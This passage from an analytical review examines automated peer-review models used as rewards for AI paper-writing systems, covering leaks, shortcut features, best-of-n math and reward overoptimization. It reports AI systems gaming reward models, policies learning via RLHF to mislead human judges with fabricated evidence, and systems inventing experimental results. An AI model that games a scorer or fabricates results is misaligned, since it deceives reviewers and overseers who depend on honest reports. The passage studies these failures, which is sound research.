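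Accuracy also depends heavily on which papers the model compares. PaperScorer did well on the ICLR papers with the lowest and highest ratings, but every model's accuracy was close to chance near the middle of the range. The committees' decisions on those papers are also close to chance, so no model could predict them very well. This is still a serious limitation for a reward model, because a policy's drafts tend to be similar.

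Instructing a model to be strict does not help it distinguish accepted papers from rejected ones. When Konan and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Flash to be critical and reject when uncertain, it correctly rejected 76% of the rejected papers, up from 33%. But it also turned down many more of the accepted papers, so its overall accuracy stayed at about 51%.

Some evidence suggests that the trained models learn more than fashion. Among 678 ICLR 2025 papers, PaperScorer's probability correlated with later citations at about 0.25, almost as strongly as the human review scores did, at 0.26. This result covers only one year of one conference, and citations have the faults discussed earlier.

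### Leaks in the training data

The way a dataset was assembled can also reveal whether a paper was accepted. Accepted papers usually appear online in a final version with the authors' names, while rejected papers remain anonymous. Konan and colleagues checked the 2022 data behind The AI Scientist's automated reviewer and found author names on 100% of the accepted papers and 0.6% of the rejected ones. Acknowledgments appeared in 74.5% of the accepted papers and 2.8% of the rejected ones.

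A model trained on these papers could be almost perfect just by looking for names. The AI Scientist's reviewer was only prompted, so it could not learn this from the data, but a language model may still treat names and acknowledgments as signs that a paper has been published. Conference reviewers do not have these clues, so comparing the system's accuracy on such papers with the consistency of human committees is unfair to the humans, even apart from the fact that the committees judged different papers.

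Removing authors' names does not always remove the signs that a paper was accepted. For ICLR 2024, accepted papers are public only in their final versions. Konan and colleagues blanked out the names and affiliations, but the image model remained suspiciously accurate, apparently because the author block had shifted the rest of the page. They dropped that year, and for the other years they used the same kind of version for accepted and rejected papers and removed names, acknowledgments, code links and the reference list.

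Weng and colleagues trained CycleReviewer on papers from 2024, using the LaTeX source (the typesetting files) where they could get it and converted PDFs otherwise. In a different set of 2024 papers, Konan and colleagues found the source for 78.7% of accepted papers and 41.2% of rejected ones. If CycleReviewer's data had a similar imbalance, CycleReviewer might have learned to give LaTeX papers higher scores. This would raise the scores of all CycleResearcher's drafts, which are in LaTeX, without changing which draft scores highest.

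Konan and colleagues also looked for cues that depend on position. When they reversed the order of the pages or sections and retrained the models, accuracy fell by only 1.2 or 1.3 points, so the models do not depend much on what comes first. The test does not show whether they rely on length, figures or layout, because reversing the order leaves those unchanged.

Konan and colleagues also tested appearance more directly by shrinking ten pages into a single image. The untrained version of the model could recover about 30% of the text from this image, compared with 80% from full-size pages. Accuracy fell from 68.3% to 66.1%, the same as the model given the full text. A paper's overall appearance therefore seems to predict its outcome about as well as its words do. Konan and colleagues call this a conjecture, because the model may still use the text that remains legible, and titles, headings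 and large tables could contain a lot of useful information.

Removing leaks keeps them from inflating the accuracy figures, but it does not remove shortcut features such as paper length. Longer papers are accepted more often, so a model that relies on length has learned a real pattern in peer review.

### What accompanies acceptance at ICLR

Other properties of a paper also correlate with acceptance. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (Jung, Pyeon and colleagues, 2025) studied 28,358 ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2025. The conference accepted 43.96% of the papers that came with code, data or other supplementary material, and 32.54% of those that did not. Papers on arXiv also had a higher acceptance rate than the rest.

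For papers from 2025, the number of tables correlated with the contribution score at about 0.1, and the number of equations at about 0.05. In 2022 and 2023, when reviewers scored technical and empirical novelty separately, papers with more tables and figures got slightly higher scores for empirical novelty but slightly lower ones for technical novelty. Each of these correlations explains less than 2% of the variation in scores.

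Up to 2023, papers that were easier to read did very slightly better. In 2024 and 2025, accepted papers were harder to read than rejected ones by standard readability formulas, although their sentences were shorter (the correlation between words per sentence and acceptance was −0.17). Kusumegi and colleagues instead found that at ICLR 2024, complex prose went with lower scores in papers that showed signs of language model use. Jung and colleagues did not separate those papers from the rest. In either case, a reward model trained on reviews from before 2023 would have learned a preference that no longer held two years later.

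PaperScorer was also less accurate on papers newer than its training data. Its image model was right about 62.6% of 2026 ICLR papers when trained without any papers from that year, compared with 66.5% when trained with some. The 2026 scores were harder to predict partly because they were reset to their values before the discussion.

Jung and colleagues advise authors to submit early, release code and use tables and equations, but acknowledge that their results are only correlations. A team that releases its code has usually finished it, and may have had more time, money or experience. A team with a weak paper therefore could not use the 11-point gap in acceptance to predict how much following the advice would help.

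### A constant guess as a benchmark

Weng and colleagues report that CycleReviewer's mean absolute error in predicting paper scores was 26.89% lower than that of individual human reviewers. Individual reviewers are surprisingly easy to beat on this measure, so the result does not show that the model is the better judge.

A natural way to test reviewers is to compare each one's score with the average of the paper's other reviewers. Suppose that a paper has *n* reviewers, that scores have variance *V*, and that a share *r* of it comes from differences between papers. The expected squared errors are

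$$\text{one reviewer: } V\left[(1-r)+\frac{1-r}{n-1}\right],\qquad \text{constant guess: } V\left[r+\frac{1-r}{n-1}\right]$$

The constant guess is the average score of all papers, so making it requires no reading. The expressions for the two errors differ only in their first terms, so the constant guess has the smaller error whenever *r* is below one half, however many reviewers there are. Under the 2014 NeurIPS score model, *V* is 2.79 and *r* is 0.46. With three reviewers, the squared error is about 2.27 for one reviewer and about 2.04 for the constant guess.

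The reviewer does worse than the constant guess because the reviewer's own opinion adds error. For comparison with CycleReviewer, the table gives absolute errors, converted from squared errors by assuming normally distributed errors and three reviewers per paper. Huang's estimates of *r* for ICLR range from 0.38 to 0.58, depending on the year.

| Share of variance between papers | Constant guess compared with one reviewer |
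|---|---|
| 0.30 | 21% less error |
| 0.38 | 14% less error |
| 0.46 | 5% less error |
| 0.58 | 12% more error |

A model that exactly predicted the average score all reviewers would give would have 42% less error than one reviewer, whatever the value of *r*. CycleReviewer's 26.89% reduction lies between this and the constant guess, so if Weng and colleagues measured the errors in roughly this way, it has probably learned something from the papers. But comparing it with individual reviewers overstates its achievement. In 2018, Kang and colleagues used the better benchmark, which was to always predict the average criterion score, and found that their models improved on it only slightly.

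A similar problem affects accuracy when most papers are rejected. Konan and colleagues gave PaperScorer's predictions to Claude Code, an AI agent that was reviewing 500 ICLR papers, and the agent's accuracy on accept-or-reject decisions rose from 63.0% to 70.6%. Since 70% of the papers were rejected, rejecting every paper would have been 70% accurate.

A model that gives every draft the same score is useless as a reward, so developers need to know how often a model ranks the better of two papers higher. In ICLR's data, PaperScorer gave a random accepted paper a higher probability of acceptance than a random rejected one about 74% of the time. Developers would need the same figure for pairs of drafts from their own policy.

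### Editing papers to see how the score changes

All of these results are for unaltered papers. Finding out what a reward model would encourage requires changing a paper and scoring it again.

Konan and colleagues had OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, edit 30 accepted ICLR 2026 papers that had low presentation scores and a 45% to 50% chance of acceptance according to their text model. Codex edited one section at a time and saved up to four versions. It could change the framing, order and technical explanation, but not the numerical results. The predicted chance of acceptance rose by 5.4% to 6.1% for edits to the experiments and discussion, 4.7% for the methods, and 3.9% to 4.2% for the introduction and background.

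These gains may be partly an artefact, because they seem to be the largest change among the versions of each section. Even if edits only moved the score up or down at random, with a standard deviation of five points, the highest-scoring of four independent versions would average about five points above the original. *PaperScorer* also leaves unclear how independent the versions were. It says in one passage that the agent received the model's score after every version, and in another that the agent never saw the scores.

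Some edits lowered the score, including rewriting the story of the introduction. The most harmful was adding more evidence from the tables and figures to the discussion, for which Konan and colleagues report an effect of −29%. They interpret this as a sign that the model has learned how papers are normally organized. If so, it gives a paper a lower score when the evidence for its conclusions appears in an unusual place.

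The gains also levelled off, and the edited papers stayed below a predicted probability of 0.7. This is some reassurance that light editing cannot push a borderline paper to the top of the scale. However, the agent made only a few attempts at each section and had not been trained to raise the score.

No human reviewers saw the edited papers, so the experiment shows only how the edits affect the model's scores. In the economics experiment by Feld and colleagues, human experts gave edited papers higher ratings. Some of what raises the model's scores may therefore raise reviewers' scores too, but we can't tell how much without human ratings of the same edits.

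### When a policy controls the feature

Whether a shortcut feature does harm depends on how people use the prediction. When Konan and colleagues added PaperScorer's probability to a search engine for scientific papers, the papers that researchers had cited appeared in the top ten results more often. These were existing papers that nobody had written to score well on PaperScorer, so if long papers tend to be better, the reason hardly matters for search.

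A policy in training decides how long its papers are. The same increase in length can then mean quite different things:

| What makes the paper longer | Reward model's score | Human rating | The research |
|---|---|---|---|
| More well-designed experiments | Rises | Rises | Improves |
| A derivation that impresses reviewers but proves nothing new | Rises | Rises | No change |
| Repetition that reviewers skip | Rises | No change | No change |

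The table assumes a model that relies on length alone. Human-written papers are often longer because they report more experiments. The model learns the average relationship between length and score across human papers, whatever made them long. It does not learn how lengthening a particular paper would change its score, because its training data contain no such case.

Suppose each additional thousand words in a human paper is associated with a rating 0.2 points higher. A model fitted to these papers predicts the same increase. If a policy adds 3,000 words of repetition, the predicted rating rises by 0.6 points, while reviewers would leave theirs unchanged or lower it out of irritation. Testing the model again on old reviews would not reveal the problem, because its accuracy on human papers has not changed.

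The policy can also write papers much longer than those for which the relationship held. In the simple ICLR model, each standard deviation of length multiplies the odds of acceptance by 1.6, with no upper limit. A paper with an even chance of acceptance would reach 62% with one extra standard deviation of length and 80% with three, if nothing else about it changed. Once all of a policy's drafts are long, length no longer helps identify which of them contains more research, but the model still predicts a higher chance of acceptance for each of them because of its length.

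Page limits, the work of writing and the risk of annoying a reviewer discourage human authors from padding their papers. A policy can easily add text, equations and references, so even a small weight on these features can matter. The penalty for mentioning a limitation is too small to help much in predicting decisions, but a policy can avoid it by leaving the limitations out.

A larger model that captures more of a paper's meaning should be harder to mislead with simple repetition. But its training loss would still be the same whether it relied on the soundness of the work or on how sound work usually looks, as long as both predicted the decision equally well. In *PaperScorer*, models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters were about equally accurate.

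Papers written by a policy may also be unlike anything in the training data. When Konan and colleagues tested the ICLR model on the arXiv papers, it identified only half of the accepted ones. Moving the threshold did not improve its accuracy, because the model ranked the papers badly. The change from ICLR to arXiv is small, since people wrote both sets of papers in the same field and the same years. AI-generated papers are a bigger change, and a model's accuracy on ICLR does not show that it can score them accurately.

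## Why selecting for high scores raises scores faster than quality

Selecting papers with a reward model could improve quality less than a developer expects, even if the model judges AI-generated papers as accurately as human-written ones. Selection can only act on differences between drafts, and drafts from one policy may differ much more in presentation than in substance.

### A score as the sum of three parts

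Suppose that a draft's score is

$$Y=w_S\,S+w_P\,P+e$$

Here *S* is the draft's substance and *P* its presentation, both on a ten-point scale. The weights *w_S* and *w_P* are how much each counts towards the score, and *e* is error unrelated to either. If the three parts are independent and follow normal distributions, the winner of best-of-*n* selection will exceed an average draft in substance by

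$$\rho\,\sigma_S\,m_n,\qquad \rho=\frac{w_S\,\sigma_S}{\sqrt{w_S^2\sigma_S^2+w_P^2\sigma_P^2+\sigma_e^2}}$$

on average. Each σ is a standard deviation, and ρ is the correlation between substance and score. The last factor, *m_n*, is the expected maximum of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.85 for three drafts (the number per prompt in CycleResearcher), 1.54 for 10, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. The winner's score is on average *m_n* standard deviations above the mean, and each of those brings ρ standard deviations of substance with it. Going from 100 drafts to 1,000 costs ten times as much and adds less than a third to the gain.

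### Human papers and drafts from one model

The table applies this formula to two sets of 100 papers, using made-up but plausible numbers. Both weights are 0.5, and the error has a standard deviation of 0.4 points.

| | Human submissions | Drafts from one model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of substance | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Standard deviation of presentation | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Correlation between substance and score | 0.68 | 0.15 |
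| Winner's gain in score | 2.20 | 1.63 |
| Winner's gain in presentation | 1.43 | 1.94 |
| Winner's gain in substance | 2.06 | 0.08 |

Both columns use the same scorer, but it picks a much better paper from the human submissions and mostly a better-presented one from the model's drafts. A developer who measured the correlation of 0.68 on conference papers and applied it to the drafts would expect substance to improve by 0.34 points, more than four times the actual gain. Even if the drafts' presentation varied as little as their substance, the gain would be only 0.12 points, because the selected drafts would then owe their high scores mostly to scoring error.

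Among human papers, substance and presentation probably go together, which makes scores look like an even better measure of substance. If the two correlate at 0.3, the correlation between substance and score rises to 0.77. Among a policy's drafts, substance and presentation could instead be negatively correlated, for instance if drafts that leave out awkward results read better. In this example, a correlation below −0.2 would make the highest-scoring draft worse, on average, than a random one. No negative correlation could have this effect among the human papers, because their substance varies too much.

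*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) found a similar gap for chatbot answers. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with reference ratings across all answers, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Much of the overall agreement came from prompts where all the answers were good or all were bad. Choosing the answer GPT-5 scored highest achieved 21.0% of the improvement over a random choice that a perfect choice would have achieved.

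By the formula above, that share should equal the correlation among answers to the same prompt, since a perfect scorer has a ρ of 1. Landesberg's results for five judges on about 500 prompts fit this well:

| Judge | Correlation, all answers | Correlation, same prompt | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
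| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

In these tests, the answers came from several versions of Llama. Landesberg also ran a pilot in which one model wrote all four answers, which is closer to how a policy is trained. The overall correlation was 0.70, but it was 0.29 among answers to the same prompt, and selection achieved only 2.2% of the possible improvement. The pilot used 24 prompts, so the 2.2% figure is very imprecise.

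Easy comparisons can hide a judge's weakness at hard ones. When Landesberg added deliberately unhelpful answers to the main test, GPT-5's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, although it was no better at the hard choices. Conference submissions include many clearly weak papers, which would raise a reward model's overall correlation in the same way. Coarse scores also cause ties. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave equal scores to 67% of the pairs of answers to the same prompt. Whole-number ratings from 1 to 6 would probably produce even more ties.

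### Random errors and fixed errors

Human reviewers make both random errors, which change each time someone scores a draft, and fixed errors, which stay the same. A frozen reward model, which does not change while the policy trains, gives a draft the same score every time, so its errors are fixed.

Developers can detect random error by scoring the winning draft again. In the example, the best of the 100 drafts gained 1.63 points, of which 0.97 came from presentation, 0.62 from error and 0.04 from substance. If that error is random, the draft's lead would shrink to about 1.01 points when new reviewers scored it. Averaging several ratings of every draft before choosing would reduce this drop. Neither method helps with a fixed error, because the reward model would repeat it in every rating.

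In training, random errors also average out across drafts. If a long derivation raises a draft's score by 0.3 points and random error has a standard deviation of 1 point, comparing one draft that has the derivation with one that doesn't shows almost nothing about its effect. But with 1,000 drafts of each kind, the difference between their average scores has a standard error of only 0.045 points, so the effect is clear. Random error therefore slows the policy's learning but doesn't change what it eventually learns.

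The same averaging makes a fixed error easier to learn. If the derivation adds nothing to the research but the reward model always gives it 0.3 points, the policy will learn to write derivations as reliably as it would learn a real improvement. Averaging several reward models removes only the errors they do not share.

### The rise and fall of the true reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) were the first to measure this problem systematically, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They needed far more ratings than they could afford to buy from people, so they replaced human judges with a six-billion-parameter reward model. This "gold" model compared pairs of answers to ordinary chatbot prompts, and they trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 of the comparisons. They then optimized policies against the smaller models and checked the results with the gold model.

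The smaller model's score kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and then fell. Gao and colleagues related the gold score to how far the policy had moved from its starting point, which they measured with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

For each draft *y*, the ratio is the probability that the new policy π writes it divided by the probability that the starting policy π₀ does. The divergence is the average natural logarithm of this ratio over the new policy's drafts, and it is zero if the policies are identical. If the new policy wrote only drafts that made up a tenth of the starting policy's output, in the same relative proportions, the divergence would be ln 10, or about 2.3.

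With best-of-*n* selection, the winning drafts take the place of the new policy's drafts. If a draft scores higher than a share *u* of the policy's drafts, selection makes it *nu*^(*n*−1) times as likely to be the result. The average of log *u* for the winners is −1/*n*, so the divergence is

$$\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score's gain over the starting policy closely followed

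$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

where RL stands for reinforcement learning. The constants *a* and *b* differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Roughly, *a* is how fast the true reward rises at first, and *b* is how strongly overoptimization pulls it down. The table uses *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.2 as an illustration.

| Drafts | KL divergence | *d* | Gain in true reward |
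|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.82 | 3.58 | 1.02 |

For best-of-*n*, the true reward peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*), which is about 1,400 drafts in this example. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, before testing it on up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller *b*, so they could be optimized further before the true reward fell. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger divergence than best-of-*n* to reach the same reward, so the divergence at which one method peaks can't be used to predict where the other will.

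Random error alone does not explain the fall. If the reward model's score is the true reward *X* plus independent, normally distributed noise *Z*, each extra point of score brings

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

points of true reward on average. This fraction is never negative, so the true reward would rise more slowly than the score but would not fall. Gao and colleagues think the main cause of the fall is that optimization leads to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. Answer length, like the paper length discussed earlier, is one such case, and in other experiments they had seen policies write very long answers when a short one would have been better.

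The gold model corresponds to peer reviewers, not to research quality. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out any difference between what judges approve and what people really want. If reviewers themselves overvalue long derivations, their ratings could keep rising after the research stops improving.

### Later work on the curves

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model, although a quadratic in *d* was about as accurate. They used GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality. Correcting for length in the training objective did not prevent overoptimization and may have made it worse. CycleResearcher's training objective belongs to the same family of methods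 and also corrects for length, so the correction may not prevent overoptimization there either.

More recent papers, including *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025), treat the formula for best-of-*n* divergence as an upper limit rather than an exact value, because it assumes that no two drafts are identical. If a policy always wrote the same draft, its divergence would be zero however many copies the developer compared. Aminian and colleagues also cite a theoretical result that best-of-*n* overoptimizes at large *n* when the reward model has a fixed error.

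Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of training data, whose effect the 2022 experiments had not pinned down. In their model, the true reward of possible answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A developer has *M* comparisons between answers and lets the policy move a divergence of *K* from its starting point. Whatever the training method, the gain is at most

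$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where *p* is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once *K* exceeds the logarithm, more optimization cannot raise this limit, because the comparisons don't contain enough information to identify better answers. For best-of-*n*, this means that the useful number of drafts grows at most roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. The limit is also proportional to σ. With the 0.2-point spread of substance in the earlier example, even a perfect reward could not gain more than 0.54 points from 100 drafts.

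Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, much smaller reward models and up to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score grew roughly in proportion to the square root of log *M*, where *M* is the number of comparisons. That square root rises by only 40% between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The pattern also held when random noise reversed 33.6% of the comparisons, which supports the view that random errors delay learning rather than misdirect it. However, a curve based on log *M* fitted almost as well in many of the tests, and no human judges took part.

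### Approval without correctness

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether a policy can learn to win human judges' approval without doing better work, which none of the experiments above did. The tasks were programming problems and questions about long stories. The policies were trained on automatic rewards meant to imitate human judgment. People had ten minutes to judge a program and three minutes to judge an answer to a question.

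| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Wrong outputs accepted, before | Wrong outputs accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, judgments of similar answers | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, the two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The trained models produced more convincing fabricated evidence and more consistent arguments for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the human judges wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the answers improved, and the wrong ones misled people far less often.

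The question-answering results are weaker than they first appeared. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) examined the code and found that the reward models never received the stories. The policy received stories cut so short that about 86–88% of the questions were impossible to answer from them. It therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly and could raise its reward mainly by learning to sound right.

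Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with the full stories, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the other changes but withheld the full stories, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the stories accounted for most of the improvement. They did not repeat the human study, and they examined the programming task only briefly. They report that the original team replied that limited information is part of realistic human evaluation.

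A scorer of research papers normally works without the source, because reviewers read the argument without seeing the experiments behind it. Withholding the source from an ordinary chatbot's reward model, by contrast, looks like a mistake. Together, the two studies suggest that training on approval improves correctness when the scorer can check the answer against its source, and may otherwise improve only persuasiveness.

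### When a higher score still means better research

Selection improves research most when the drafts differ in substance. Suppose the 100 drafts in the first example report 100 different experiments instead of variations on one, and the standard deviation of substance rises from 0.2 to 1.0. The winner's gain in substance then rises from 0.08 points to 1.54, with the same scorer and weights. A developer would therefore gain more by choosing among different projects than among write-ups of one project.

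The gain also depends on how well the scorer detects differences in substance. If only half of each difference affects the score, the gain falls from 1.54 points to 0.91.

Training also favours whichever improvement is cheapest, as in the earlier example of weighted criterion scores. Let *v* be the share of a real improvement in substance that the scorer registers, and let *c_S* and *c_P* be the effort needed to raise substance and presentation by one point. Work on substance raises the reward at least as fast as work on presentation if

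$$\frac{w_S\,v}{c_S}\ \ge\ \frac{w_P}{c_P}$$

If a scorer weights substance and presentation equally and detects every improvement, selecting for high scores favors presentation unless substance takes no more effort to improve. If the scorer detects only half of the improvement in substance, substance must take at most half as much effort to improve as presentation. These conditions are more likely to hold where experiments are quick and cheap, such as tests of small models, or where the writing is already so good that further polish barely raises the score.

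## What happened when research systems were optimized or judged on review scores

CycleResearcher trained a policy to raise predicted review scores, used the same scores to choose among the policy's drafts, and then had experts rate some of those chosen. Other teams used automated reviewers to compare finished AI-written papers or guide revisions. Human reviewers usually rated the papers lower than the automated reviewers did, but that alone does not show that optimization caused the gap.

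### CycleResearcher's training loop

Weng and colleagues fine-tuned three existing language models, with 12, 72 and 123 billion parameters, on 12,696 papers that major machine learning conferences accepted between 2022 and 2024. Given a list of references with their abstracts, each model alternates between outlining part of a paper and writing it. It starts with the motivation, introduction and methods, then covers the experiments and their invented results, and ends with the conclusion.

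In each round of reinforcement learning, the policy wrote three drafts per reference list for about a third of the 4,152 lists. It was then trained on preference pairs based on scores from the reward model, CycleReviewer, before writing the next round's drafts. CycleReviewer stayed the same as the policy changed.

The loss that training minimized had a second term besides the preference term described at the start:

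$$L=L_{\text{preference}}-\lambda\,\log \pi(y_w\mid x)$$

The preference term depends only on how much more likely the better draft *y_w* is than the worse one. It can therefore shrink while both drafts become less likely, as long as the worse draft's likelihood falls faster. The second term, with weight λ, keeps the better draft likely in absolute terms. Without it, the policy repeated itself and made serious errors, and its average score dropped to 4.91, lower than before reinforcement learning.

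In this stage of training, Weng and colleagues also cut drafts off after 18,000 tokens (words or parts of words) for the smallest policy and after 10,000 for the two larger ones. The outlines and papers used for fine-tuning averaged 28,000 tokens. Because results come late in a paper, the larger policies probably learned mostly about introductions and methods from their high-scoring drafts.

### Simulated scores before and after optimization

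The table shows CycleReviewer's average scores on a scale from 1 to 10. The accepted papers come from several conferences, and the preprints are 955 machine learning papers posted on arXiv in September 2024.

| Papers | Average score | Share CycleReviewer would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted papers by people | 5.69 | (all accepted in reality) |
| Preprints by people | 5.24 | 30% |
| The AI Scientist | 4.31 | 0% |
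| CycleResearcher 12B, no reinforcement learning | 5.12 | 30% |
| CycleResearcher 12B, without repeated rounds | 5.21 | 33% |
| CycleResearcher 12B, full training | 5.36 | 35% |
| CycleResearcher 72B, full training | 5.38 | 34% |
| CycleResearcher 123B, full training | 5.15 | 24% |

Reinforcement learning raised the smallest policy's average review score by 0.24 points, enough to overtake the preprints. Best-of-*n* selection had a much larger effect. Keeping the best of 100 drafts raised the average from 5.36 to 7.02, well above the accepted human papers.

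If the drafts' scores follow a normal distribution, a gain of 1.66 points from keeping the best of 100 drafts implies a standard deviation of about 0.66. Keeping the best of three would add about 0.56 points, more than twice the gain from reinforcement learning. Most of the optimization in this study therefore came from selecting the best drafts.

### What the experts thought

Weng and colleagues asked three experts in natural language processing to rate papers under ICLR 2024's guidelines and to look critically at the experimental design. Each expert read ten best-of-100 papers from CycleResearcher and ten papers from The AI Scientist. The papers had no author names, and Weng and colleagues had corrected the formatting by hand.

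| Papers | Overall | Soundness | Presentation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist | 3.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| CycleResearcher, best of 100 | 4.8 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| ICLR 2024 submissions | 5.5 | not given | not given | not given |
| ICLR 2024 accepted papers | 6.4 | not given | not given | not given |

The reward model had scored the best-of-100 papers 1.3 points above accepted human papers, but the experts' average score was 1.6 points below the average for papers accepted at ICLR.

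The experts did not rate any human papers, so they may have been stricter than ICLR's reviewers. The sample is also small. More importantly, nobody rated drafts from before reinforcement learning, or unselected drafts from after it, so CycleReviewer could have overrated this kind of paper from the start. The study shows a large gap between the reward model's scores and the experts' scores, but it does not show that training caused the gap.

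Reinforcement learning raised the reward model's score by only 0.24 points. Even if that whole increase was spurious, it would explain only about a tenth of the 2.2-point gap between 7.02 and 4.8, unless reinforcement learning also made the experts rate the papers lower. Selection added 1.66 points and is a more plausible cause. Weng and colleagues warn that a policy could exploit the reward model by focusing on superficial aspects of writing or repeating patterns that it scores too highly.

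The experts' soundness scores are a reason to be cautious about human ratings too. The experts rated CycleResearcher's papers as more sound than The AI Scientist's, even though CycleResearcher had invented its results and The AI Scientist runs its experiments. CycleResearcher's methods may have been better designed, and The AI Scientist's experiments may have contained visible mistakes. But a soundness score based on the text cannot reflect whether the experiments took place.

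### FARS and its two sets of reviewers

A large gap can also appear when nobody has optimized a system against the automated reviewer. *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that wrote 166 machine learning papers in 417 hours, for about $1,120 each. The system ran real experiments, and the developers kept weak papers and negative results in the collection.

FARS did most of its selection before any experiment began. One agent accepted research proposals, rejected them or sent them back for revision. If a proposal kept failing, the system went ahead with the best draft. Tang and colleagues used the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an automated reviewer, only afterwards to compare FARS with six other systems, so the reviewer's scores did not influence which papers FARS produced.

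Fifty-five volunteers wrote 282 reviews of 140 of the papers. Unlike ordinary conference reviewers, they could read the code, logs and raw results, and had to check each paper's claims against them. They gave overall ratings of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10, with 6 as the acceptance threshold. Their instructions were not to mark papers down for being short or for reporting a well-tested negative result.

| | Automated reviewer | Human reviewers |
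|---|---|---|
| Papers | 165 | 140 |
| Average rating | 5.00 | 3.23 |
| Papers with an average of 6 or more | 1.8% | 11.4% |

The automated reviewer gave higher scores on average than the human reviewers but put fewer papers above the threshold. Its scores must have varied less than the human scores, so subtracting a constant from them would not reproduce the human judgments. However, 14 of the 16 papers with a human average of 6 had only one reviewer, and only two of the 95 papers with at least two reviewers reached 6.

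Access to the code explains only part of the gap. Reviewers recorded an integrity violation, such as a fabricated result or a method missing from the code, in 47 of the 282 reviews. Excluding those reviews raises the average rating from 3.17 to 3.40, as calculated from the published distribution of ratings. Many of the other criticisms concerned problems visible in the paper. Reviewers found experimental weaknesses in 93% of reviews, most often too few datasets or poor evidence that the result would generalize.

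Human reviewers gave these papers average scores of 2.46 out of 4 for presentation, 2.15 for soundness and 2.00 for contribution. Contribution scores also correlated most strongly with the overall rating (0.74, compared with 0.45 for presentation). Better writing would therefore probably not have earned most of these papers a good rating.

Automated reviewers sometimes give low scores. The Stanford reviewer gave 71 papers by The AI Scientist an average score of 2.29, and six papers by CycleResearcher an average of 2.78. Both are lower than the averages from Weng's experts, although the papers were not the same.

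The Stanford reviewer's scores were lower than CycleReviewer's scores for unselected drafts, by 2.0 points for The AI Scientist and 2.6 for CycleResearcher. The drop should be larger for CycleResearcher if its policy had learned to write papers that score well with its own reward model in particular. But a difference of about half a point, based on six papers, is weak evidence of this.

### MLReplicate's ten accepted papers

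In *MLReplicate*, Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues (2026) used automated review as a filter and had people read the papers that passed. They reduced eight outstanding papers from ICML 2025 to short specifications and asked six AI systems to each write a paper from every specification. Three of the 48 attempts failed, and eight produced papers less than three pages long. The automated reviewers of a conference for AI-written research assessed the other 37 papers and accepted ten.

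Three experienced researchers then reviewed each of the ten papers, knowing that an AI system had written it. Their average ratings for the different systems fell between "borderline reject" and "reject". Agent Laboratory, which wrote five of the papers, averaged 3.2 out of 6 and received one "strong accept". All three reviewers gave a "strong reject" to the only paper from the system AI Researcher. The paper's experimental section still contained blanks such as "[Dataset Name]", which should have been enough for any careful reader to reject it.

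The human reviewers reported fabricated or unsupported claims in 59% of their evaluations. The abstract of *MLReplicate* describes this figure as a share of the automated acceptances, but there were only ten of those, so any share of them would be a multiple of 10%.

Reviewers reported fabricated or unsupported claims in only 33% of their evaluations of CycleResearcher's papers, even though they knew the papers were written by AI. CycleResearcher does not run experiments, so any new experimental results in its papers must be invented. At least one paper claimed to speed up a method, and a reviewer complained that its speedup figures contradicted each other. Human reviewers also rated CycleResearcher marginally better than the other systems, most of which do run experiments.

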